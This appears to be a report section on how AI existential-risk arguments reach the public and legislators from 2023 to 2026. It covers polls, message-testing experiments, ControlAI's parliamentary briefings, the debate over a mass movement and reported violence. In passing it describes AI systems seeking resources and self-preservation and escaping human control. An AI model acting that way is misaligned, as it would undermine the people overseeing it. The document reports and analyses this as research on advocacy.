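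### Whether Yudkowsky is the right messenger

Some of Yudkowsky's admirers thought he was poorly suited to addressing the public. After he gave a short TED talk in 2023, one of them called him the reason they worked in the field and one of the cleverest people alive, but said his condescension made listeners look for reasons to disagree. The critic argued that people are very hard to win back once they have taken sides. Someone replied that the audience had given him a standing ovation, probably because he was blunt and visibly upset and did not seem to want status. The critic agreed that this talk had not sounded condescending and that a lack of polish might do no harm.

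MIRI partly conceded the point about Yudkowsky but rejected the one about bluntness. It said in its 2024 strategy that it was not trying to make him more famous and would like to invest in a different spokesperson, though it gave his limited time and energy as the reason. It did not intend to soften the message, whoever delivered it. peterbarnett said he could see why some people found Yudkowsky's other writing off-putting or arrogant, and recommended the book as more measured. Alexander gave Soares some of the credit for the book's more measured tone.

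Journalists' reactions to the book were still often polarised, by MIRI's account. It is hard to attribute this to Yudkowsky's manner, because a claim that everyone will die and a demand for a worldwide ban would probably divide reviewers however politely they were expressed. Separating the effects of the messenger from those of the message would require giving similar audiences the same argument in different tones or from different speakers. In December 2025 MIRI was still planning to hire someone to measure which of its arguments worked.

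## 2023 to 2026: what the public and legislators understand, and what changes their views

While MIRI was working out how to write for general readers, pollsters and other campaigners were asking ordinary people what they thought of the danger. Someone who meets the argument might understand it, agree with it, consider it more urgent than problems such as hospital waiting lists, or act on it. These responses are easy to confuse, but a person might write to their member of parliament about the danger without being able to explain the argument. Most of the research is about agreement. Some of it covers priority, and very little covers understanding or action.

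### What Americans thought in 2023

In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter that called for a pause, the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults online and weighted their answers to match the population. It found that 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, so most Americans already accepted something close to the argument's first step. Fifty-one percent supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, 25% opposed one, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

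Fewer people accepted the conclusion, and the number depended heavily on the question asked. The first row of the table comes from a YouGov poll taken at about the same time, and the other rows come from Rethink Priorities.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is AI likely to cause human extinction? (no time limit) | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Is it likely to do so within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
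| Is it likely to do so within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Which of these threats is the likeliest cause of extinction? | 4% chose AI |
| How much do you worry about AI's effects in daily life? | Under 10% a lot or more |

On the fourth question, 42% chose nuclear war, and AI ranked below an asteroid impact. How a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. When Monmouth University asked about "computers that can think for themselves", 9% expected more good than harm from them, compared with 48% when Rethink Priorities asked about artificial intelligence and offered more possible answers.

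The answers vary so much that many respondents probably had no settled view. Rethink Priorities warned that the topic was new to most of them and that some answers might be *pseudo-opinions*, made up on the spot in response to the question.

Later in 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons that those who disagreed gave in their own words. Many said that other threats were more pressing, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Another 8.8% thought AI would stay under human control, and 5% said it could do no harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous.

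These written answers are some of the best available evidence of how well people understand the argument. The very few respondents who thought the danger depended on a sentient machine had probably misunderstood it. Specialists also make the more common objections. However, respondents had seen only a one-sentence statement, so their answers can't show whether they would have followed the reasoning behind it. The analysis also leaves out people who agreed with the statement, and they may have been no better at explaining their view.

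Other pollsters have used the same statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares two of their polls, in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Harvard selects its students largely for academic ability, so if clever people accepted the conclusion more readily, one would expect the students to agree more often than the voters. But the students also differed from the voters in age, politics and much else, and they answered a year later.

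### Agreeing without worrying

People can agree with the statement and still give AI a low priority. Suppose a woman thinks that nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI all deserve serious attention from governments. She agrees with the statement. If a pollster asks which threat is most likely to end humanity, she says nuclear war, and if the pollster asks what she worried about this week, she says the rent. Her answers are consistent, because agreeing with the statement doesn't require her to rank AI against her other concerns, as the pollster's questions do.

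Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, found the figures hard to reconcile, arguing that if 22% of people think extinction within 50 years is at least moderately likely, at least 22% should worry a lot. But people often worry little about dangers that seem remote or that they can't influence. In Rethink Priorities' data, worry correlated much more strongly with expecting AI to do general harm than with expecting extinction. Its researchers suggested that people can picture losing a job more easily than extinction, and may feel that they can do something about it.

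Some people may also have hidden their views. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people will attribute to others an opinion they are embarrassed to admit. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said they thought so themselves, but respondents may just have guessed badly.

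### Polls from 2025 to September 2026

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. About 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, roughly the same share as in earlier polls. Yet respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

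Everyday worry had grown modestly. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 American adults its question about worry. A randomly chosen respondent from that survey had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. Compared with summer 2024, the chance was only 51%. Rethink Priorities noted that a majority still reported little worry.

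More general measures of concern also rose. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that half of respondents were worried about AI that August, as were 48% of those who used it every day. Regular use therefore seems neither to reassure nor to alarm people. Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for better reasoning, found that people were more concerned about what AI would do to society than to their own lives.

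In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Within days, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought that it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The majority in the title of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) includes people who saw only a moderate risk, and the share falls to 37% without them.

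Other polls that month worded their questions differently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, but they were much more worried that people would use AI to harm others. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 55% said slowing AI down would be good and 13% said it would be bad.

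Few people wanted to go as far as MIRI. Most of the 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted development to slow down. But very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought America had to develop AI faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, however, 73% said safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. Many people evidently want both safety and a lead over other countries, and their answer depends on whether the pollster makes them choose.

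It is unclear how much of this concern will last, because all four polls followed weeks of alarming news. Of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents, 69% had followed the reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People can also answer any of these questions without having heard the argument for AI existential risk.

There is less evidence on action. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people worldwide ever searched Google for "AI extinction", even after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old Californian had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search figures jump with the news, and few people who join a campaign start by searching for the word "regulation". Still, the figures suggest that reports of the teenager's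 death led more people to look into regulation than two years of warnings about extinction.

### Showing people the argument

Polls can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the headlines, so researchers have to show people the argument and see whether their views change.

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested the ten short arguments on AI Impacts' list. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and how compelling they found it, and estimated the chance again. An eleventh argument, used as a control, was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only content was that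 AI might contribute a lot to music production.

In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Estimates started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If exactly 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. One short argument therefore changes people's estimates very little, and possibly not at all.

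Participants' ratings of the arguments are hard to interpret. They rated the control, an argument about music, the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising risk estimates. One participant gave an argument four out of five and then cut an estimate from 26% to 0%. But a commenter pointed out that the control is a perfectly good argument about music, so a high rating need not mean people were answering at random.

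In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. After Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. People were responding to what they had read, and hearing an objection without a reply is a reason to become less worried. One reader nevertheless found the results embarrassing for humanity. Advocates who test only their own side of the case may find that its effect disappears once someone raises an objection.

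This is the only one of these tests that included a question about understanding. AI Impacts published the raw answers to that question but did not summarise them. The answers would have limited value anyway, because people who have misunderstood an argument usually think they have understood it.

Longer exposure had a larger effect at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his and Yudkowsky's 2025 book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that a language model trained on human writing may be better placed to interpret human values. The audience then asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

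| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up. They may have changed more because the reasons were new to them, or because they were less able to spot weaknesses in a practised speaker's argument. Their confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, which fits either explanation. The participants had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study. The survey did not test whether anyone could explain the argument.

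### Technical and plain versions

In a small pilot study, Wilson compared four ways of making the case. 100 Americans each read one text, which took about three minutes. The first text reported experts' views. The second explained that AI systems take goals literally and seek resources and self-preservation to achieve them. The third used an analogy about superintelligence, and the fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks.

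The story did best, with an average score of 1.88 for increased concern, and the technical text did worst, with 1.24. Supporters of plain language would predict this, but differences that large between the four texts would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The 79% figure is also unreliable. Wilson asked people how the text had affected them and did not measure their concern beforehand, so anyone who wanted to be agreeable could say it had worked. Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and family.

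After many conversations, Wilson had come to believe that people doubt the risks because they don't understand them. The study can't confirm this, because a vivid story may make readers more concerned without helping them understand anything new.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported a much larger set of three experiments on headlines, with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. This counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as bias. But a headline contains hardly any argument, so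 the experiments provide little evidence about whether people can follow one.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, asked Americans and Dutch people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without suggesting AI as an answer. Participants then read an article or watched a video about AI and made the list again. More of them listed AI the second time, but this is partly a test of memory because they had just read or watched something about it.

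### Which message people would act on

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation tested which messages might get people to act. It showed 1,063 Americans four short messages at a time, drawn at random from a set of 18, with three on each of six themes. Participants picked the message that would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to. Each participant did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last, behind inequality and mental health.

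The method measures only the messages' relative appeal, and no participant actually signed anything. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages still has to call one of them the worst. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also pull down a whole theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average would have been zero. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme across all demographic groups, but their own breakdown ranks it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

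Even so, the result fits the surveys. When people are asked about each fear separately, about as many are concerned about losing control of AI as about jobs, but far more choose jobs when they have to pick one.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three findings from psychology: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being able to face such a message, and that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". This is close to the narrow-audience view, but with temperament in place of intelligence. They admit to having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The claim of incapacity also goes well beyond what they tested, since people can find one message less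 motivating than another and still be able to think about both.

### Whether experts' opinions help

In AI Impacts' test, the argument from expert opinion did worst, but this may be because people do defer to experts on technical subjects. The text quoted median expert estimates of only 0.4% to 5%. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that most participants had started with a higher figure, so deferring to the experts would have meant lowering it.

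A participant who began at 20%, read that experts say 5%, and gave both figures equal weight would end at 12.5%, having become less worried by deferring to the experts. The commenter wanted to test the effect of naming individuals with more extreme views, such as Hinton or Bengio, with LeCun as a comparison. Wilson's expert text came closer to this, since it named several well-known signatories of the 2023 letter and did not suggest that the risk was small, but its effect on concern fell between those of the story and the technical text.

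The 2023 polls on a pause hint that endorsement by technology leaders has at most a modest effect on support. One version of YouGov's question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that some had signed and that others disagreed. Support was 58% to 61% across YouGov's versions and 51% in Rethink Priorities' poll. The weaker endorsement could explain the gap, but support was still 60% in another YouGov version that also mentioned opposition.

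People may also be influenced by politicians. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Better explanations alone would not obviously have moved only liberals, since both groups had seen the same progress in AI and conservatives are not noticeably worse at following arguments. Politicians' positions may have contributed to the difference. Donald Trump wants America to lead the AI race, while the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. However, the figures don't prove that voters followed them, and Steve Bannon, who is on the right, has also called for federal action.

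### Rewriting an argument that did badly

The argument that AI Impacts calls "powerful black boxes" was one of the worst at raising estimates. It is about how hard it is to predict what a finished AI system will do. The table goes through the argument's phrases in order, and the right-hand column, read from top to bottom, forms one possible rewrite.

| Original wording | Problem for a lay reader | Rewrite |
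|---|---|---|
| "developed technology largely through understanding relevant mechanisms" | No example, and "mechanisms" suggests gears | An engineer who designs a bridge can say what each part is for. |
| "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors" | Sounds as if the AI acts at random, and leaves unclear what anyone modifies | Nobody designs a chatbot that way. It starts as a huge list of random numbers that turns out nonsense, and a computer keeps adjusting the numbers until the answers are good. |
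| "the mechanisms the systems themselves ultimately use" | The reader must separate how people make the AI from how it works afterwards | The company can see that the answers are good, but it can't read the numbers and find out why. |
| "more likely to produce undesired consequences" | Could mean a spelling mistake | So it can't be sure what the system will do in a situation that nobody has tried. |
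| "the scale of undesired consequences may be catastrophic" | No hint of what the catastrophe is | When a chatbot goes wrong, somebody gets a bad recipe. If a system that ran a country's power stations went wrong, many people could die. |

The original's second sentence is the biggest obstacle for readers. In 37 words it covers how engineers make AI systems, how they don't make them, and what follows. Readers who already know how training works will recognise all of this immediately, but everyone else has to learn three things in one sentence. The rewrite is longer because it includes the missing steps.

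The rewrite also makes the argument's weakness easier to see. A power supply failure would be terrible, but it would not be extinction. AI Impacts' list of counterarguments includes the objections that harm from poorly understood systems need not be large enough to threaten humanity, and that people have often used things without knowing how they work. Bakers relied on yeast for thousands of years before anybody knew what it was. Readers of the rewrite might therefore understand the argument better but agree with it less. Grace and Young had considered this one of their weakest arguments, so it may have scored badly because participants judged it correctly, but about 45 readers per argument is too few to be sure.

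In a better experiment, half the participants would read each version, and all of them would explain in their own words why a company can't predict what its system will do. People who didn't know which version a participant had read could then mark the answers. This would measure understanding separately from agreement.

*Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, a LessWrong post, goes much further and leaves out nearly all the steps of the argument. It offers a script for casual conversation, which says that people are going to make something smarter than themselves, and that by default it will treat people as people have treated the species they wiped out by accident. According to the post, this has worked well as long as the speaker is patient and doesn't argue or get drawn into details such as what "smarter" means.

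That is probably good advice for keeping a conversation friendly. But a speaker who avoids discussing what "smarter" means won't find out whether the listener is thinking only of book learning. The writer is not very confident in the script and has not tested it.

### Briefing legislators

ControlAI, a campaign group in London, has made the best-known attempt to put the case to politicians one at a time. Between late 2024 and May 2025, its staff briefed more than 70 members of the UK's legislatures. According to a LessWrong post by Leticia García, one of the ControlAI staff, just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

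Most of these legislators had heard little about the subject before. García estimated that around four in five were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from occasionally using a chatbot, for instance to help with a speech. Members have few staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. So most of these legislators had no technical background and little time to acquire one.

ControlAI asked the people it met to support a public statement in favour of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had done so. The totals for people met and supporters come from different dates, so dividing one by the other would not give a success rate. ControlAI also reported both totals itself. Legislators who accept a meeting about AI are probably more interested in it than those who refuse, and there was no comparison group of legislators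 who heard nothing.

Even so, signing such a statement is closer to real action than anything in the message tests, since a politician who signs may have to defend it to voters and party leaders. Signing is weaker evidence of understanding. The statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and it says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. A legislator could sign it after following every step of the argument, or because of the people cited in the first sentence.

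## 2025 to 2026: a mass movement or expert credibility

The people who argued about audiences in 2025 and 2026 mostly did not discuss whether those audiences could understand the arguments. Akshyae Singh, who trains online video makers to talk about AI safety, said he could explain the danger to his parents. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and opposes a popular movement, worries that outsiders lack the background to contribute much. But most of his objections concern leverage and harm, so they would hold even if every voter understood the argument perfectly.

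### The case for a crowd

Singh is one of three campaigners in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 essay that argues for a broad movement. For years, safety advocates relied on researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach in private, and according to the essay, this has not worked. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to act on AI in any case. He argues that organised voters will shape what it does, and that Congress will ignore the people who worry about extinction if they stay out of politics.

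The risk of extinction alone had not brought many people onto the streets. In March 2026 the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's offices drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. McCoy thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these the symptoms, and says the disease is a group of investors and executives gathering enormous power with nothing to restrain them.

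John Sherman, a former television producer who took up the subject after reading Yudkowsky's article in TIME, also cares most about extinction but wants to bring people to the issue by "side roads", through their other worries about AI. The essay describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the neighbourhood school, the parents don't know what their teenager does on ChatGPT, and their older daughter wants to leave college and work in construction. All four have a reason to join a campaign against the AI companies without first believing in the risk of extinction.

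Local opposition has some leverage. By August 2026 protests against data centres had stopped nearly $100 billion worth of projects in America, according to Mint's *The AI backlash is only getting started*. It is less clear that local concerns will lead people to worry about extinction, as Sherman wants. The father in Ohio might be satisfied if the company builds its data centre in the next county, although this does nothing about extinction. The essay gives no example of a campaign that led people from one concern to the other. Singh replies that people in the field rarely try anything without absolute proof that it will work.

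### Whether the movement would forget extinction

Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, predicts that the founders of such a movement would lose control of it. People would join because of jobs, the environment or a dislike of technology companies, and those causes are easier to campaign on than loss of control over AI.

Leicht adds two reasons why extinction is a poor cause to hold a movement together. A movement needs simple, lasting demands, but the useful demands change with the technology. He thinks a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been unworkable by 2025. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united a very mixed crowd behind one policy, and nobody could then lead that crowd to another. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see from the number of deaths whether the last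 measure worked, but there is no such number for the risk of extinction.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a LessWrong post, replies that a movement against AI is coming whether or not Leicht wants one, so people worried about extinction should join and try to steer it. In the comments, Leicht agreed that the movement was coming, but he doubted that they could steer it precisely enough to get helpful laws, and he thought that joining it would damage their own cause.

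Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, climate groups and the Women's March as partners, alongside Stop the AI Race, in a national walkout on 20 October 2026. It also quotes somebody who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, so the coalition had not dropped the subject of extinction. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that protesters in the San Francisco area rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters, and that the nationwide demand was for a freeze on rapid development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. But all the partners in such an alliance can support a freeze, so the walkout does not test Leicht's prediction about what happens when lawmakers offer some partners what they want and not others.

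Some critics of the industry would happily leave extinction out. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, calls the problems caused by AI "widespread and multiplying" but says that none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Someone with that view could march with Stop the AI Race and then support a law that does nothing about superintelligence.

### A halt in one country

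In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. The next month Sanders, who was now repeating MIRI's warnings in Congress, introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop data centre construction.

Leicht thought this was bad news even for people who care only about extinction. His *Press Play To Continue* argues roughly as follows:

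1. A halt can pass only with the votes of people who worry about jobs, the environment and concentrated wealth.
2. Those causes have bigger lobbies and more voters than extinction, so they will win when somebody has to give way.
3. Congress can vote for an American halt before the next election, but a treaty that binds other countries would take much longer.
4. Politicians will therefore take the quick win and put off the treaty.
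5. Chips, money and researchers will move abroad, where American voters have no say over what they build.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that US national security officials would fight a halt that applied only to America, and that the president would veto it or use it to negotiate an international one. Leicht called this an incredibly specific prediction. The officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years but not strong enough, or not interested enough, to kill it.

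A commenter on the post pointed out that the bill already deals with other countries, because it would ban the export of advanced American chips to any country without similar laws, including laws on existential risk. People who cared only about jobs would be unlikely to have thought of that, so the safety advocates probably influenced some of the details. Leicht knew about the export ban but thought it insufficient, because it doesn't cover chips already abroad or stop suppliers from moving.

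Much of this disagreement depends on how much harm a halt in one country would do. As an invented example, suppose a halt under a treaty is worth 100 points, and a movement raises its chance from 1% to 5%, an expected gain of 4 points. The movement also raises the chance of a halt in America alone from 2% to 25%. If a halt in America alone does 20 points of harm, the added expected harm is 4.6 points, and the movement does slightly more harm than good. If it does 10 points of harm, the added expected harm is only 2.3 points, and the movement is worth having. People also disagree about whether such a halt would be harmful at all. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, some people worried about extinction would welcome the delay from a data centre ban even with nothing else attached.

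In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht doubts that the meeting in Berkeley changed much. He thinks the Democratic left would have turned against AI anyway, since it already sees unrestrained corporations as a threat. He also thinks the bill has practically no chance. But he grants that advocates got Sanders interested earlier and influenced what he said, which he admits "sounds a lot like success".

### Whose credibility is at risk

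Leicht believes AI safety has two assets, credible experts and unorganised public support for regulation. He gives the example of a proposal to stop American states from passing their own AI laws. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove it from a bill, and he thinks it failed partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If rich donors had spent the previous year building a movement, the proposal's supporters could have said the opposition was paid for, and senators might have discounted all of it.

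Campaigners pay to reach larger audiences, and it works. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with another channel received 1.6 million. Those viewers may come away sincerely worried, but an opponent can point to the payment to question their concern.

In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic attracted wide attention, some Twitter users accused people warning about AI of running a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign", according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Johnston, a critic of the industry, argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusation, and says it had gained support from several politicians and even the White House.

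Leicht was right that opponents would say this. But their targets included former employees of AI companies, the kind of expert he hoped to protect by keeping them separate from a mass movement. A movement already existed by then, so we can't tell whether the experts would have been attacked less without one. They probably would still have faced some attacks, because experts in this field also depend on donors.

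Leicht's proposal is closer to McCoy's than their arguments suggest. He wants narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws on child sexual abuse material. McCoy would bring such groups into one alliance with people who fear extinction, whereas Leicht would keep them separate so that one group's mistakes don't discredit the rest. Leicht also said in a reply to a reader that democratic engagement with AI is clearly important, but that he objects to building it strategically.

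### Panic, polarisation and a race

Supporters of AI now share Yudkowsky's old fear of meddling politicians. Mint warns that countries may regulate AI "into uselessness", much as a backlash during the pandemic held back research on mRNA vaccines.

Leicht thinks the trouble begins whenever a subject becomes prominent. He expects that once voters care about AI and jobs, they will blame AI for unemployment whatever caused it, and the law will follow their mood. He would therefore keep the safety of the most advanced systems out of public view while compromise is still possible. He concedes that this delays the public's say and that it troubles him, but he argues that elected officials can legitimately try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. McCoy calls this attitude "anti-politics". Many advocates believe the industry won't compromise in private. If they are right, waiting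 gains them nothing, and Leicht accepts that raising the alarm is then rational.

One anecdote from the autumn of 2026 suggests that some politicians were alarmed. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a magazine's account of a meeting Soares had planned with one member of Congress. About six members came through the room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" But the story comes from Soares himself, and it is weak evidence of how the members would vote.

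Polarisation is a more definite worry. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that supporters are in a lot of trouble if AI divides left from right, and that this is almost inevitably happening. A Transformer reader objected that a purely left-wing movement would not persuade a right-wing administration. In YouGov's polls, liberals have grown more worried about extinction and conservatives have not, which is consistent with the concern about polarisation.

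Campaigners have tried to prevent the split. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' and teachers' unions, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, PauseAI and ControlAI. Leicht answers that an alliance of the two ends of the political spectrum can put off the moderates whose votes it needs. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sympathised with the concerns behind the Sanders bill, but the moderate Democrats Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours.

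The experimental study *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The messages changed which policies people preferred, but people became less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. This gives some reason to think that the public will split less sharply over AI than it has over earlier economic shocks, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build mass protests by talking about jobs. The study did not test messages about extinction.

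The fear of starting a race has changed most. Safety advocates once kept quiet to avoid revealing how much power AI might bring, and the founding of OpenAI after *Superintelligence* suggests their fear was reasonable. Secrecy can't achieve much now that the companies advertise their aims. People on all sides worry instead about what happens if one competitor stops alone. According to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, a former software engineer at a protest outside OpenAI in November 2026 said that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would get ahead, and if only America slowed down, China would. He concluded that only a treaty would work. Leicht starts from the same problem but thinks a treaty is too hard to get in time.

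Warnings can do harm without starting a race. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate control of it. If that is right, private warnings to officials could do the same harm as public ones.

### Violence

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Many people outside the field made approving jokes about the attack online.

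Transformer's essay acknowledges that someone who is certain everyone will die may think arson the lesser evil. It recommends more organising, because a movement gives angry people something else to do. It also points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives that would be expected if warnings of catastrophe reliably caused violence.

Even if organising calms people, it has to calm them enough to offset the larger audience. If one listener in ten million turns violent, a message that reaches 20 million people produces two attackers. If a movement halves that rate but doubles the audience to 40 million, there are still two attackers.

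Keeping quiet about extinction wouldn't remove the danger of violence either. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* reports that somebody fired 13 shots that same month at the home of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The local grievances that McCoy and Sherman want to build on can attract violent people even without Yudkowsky's warnings about extinction.

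Careless statements by campaigners are easier to control. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Clips had appeared in which he told podcast listeners that the right reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the race down. Leicht had warned that public campaigns produce overzealous statements, which opponents then use against everyone in the field.

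Most protesters have gone no further than marches and fasting. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) describes a 22-year-old whose hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters reached its tenth day on 2 December. Pho found the movement's advocates much less open to drastic measures than their talk of an apocalypse would suggest.

### What happened when insiders agreed

If AI researchers and executives are the audience that counts, 2026 should have been a turning point. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in an early copy. It says there is a real risk that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed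 the statement and that Altman said the world might have to pace AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, soon signed it too, when it had 1,293 signatures, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*.

In September several company heads endorsed slowing AI development. The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and vowed never to "stifle" AI. In late November Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry.

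Large numbers of technical people can come to take the danger seriously, but their agreement did not quickly bring a law. The signatories had in effect predicted this when they wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By asking the American government to support an international effort, these insiders conceded that they don't have enough leverage by themselves.

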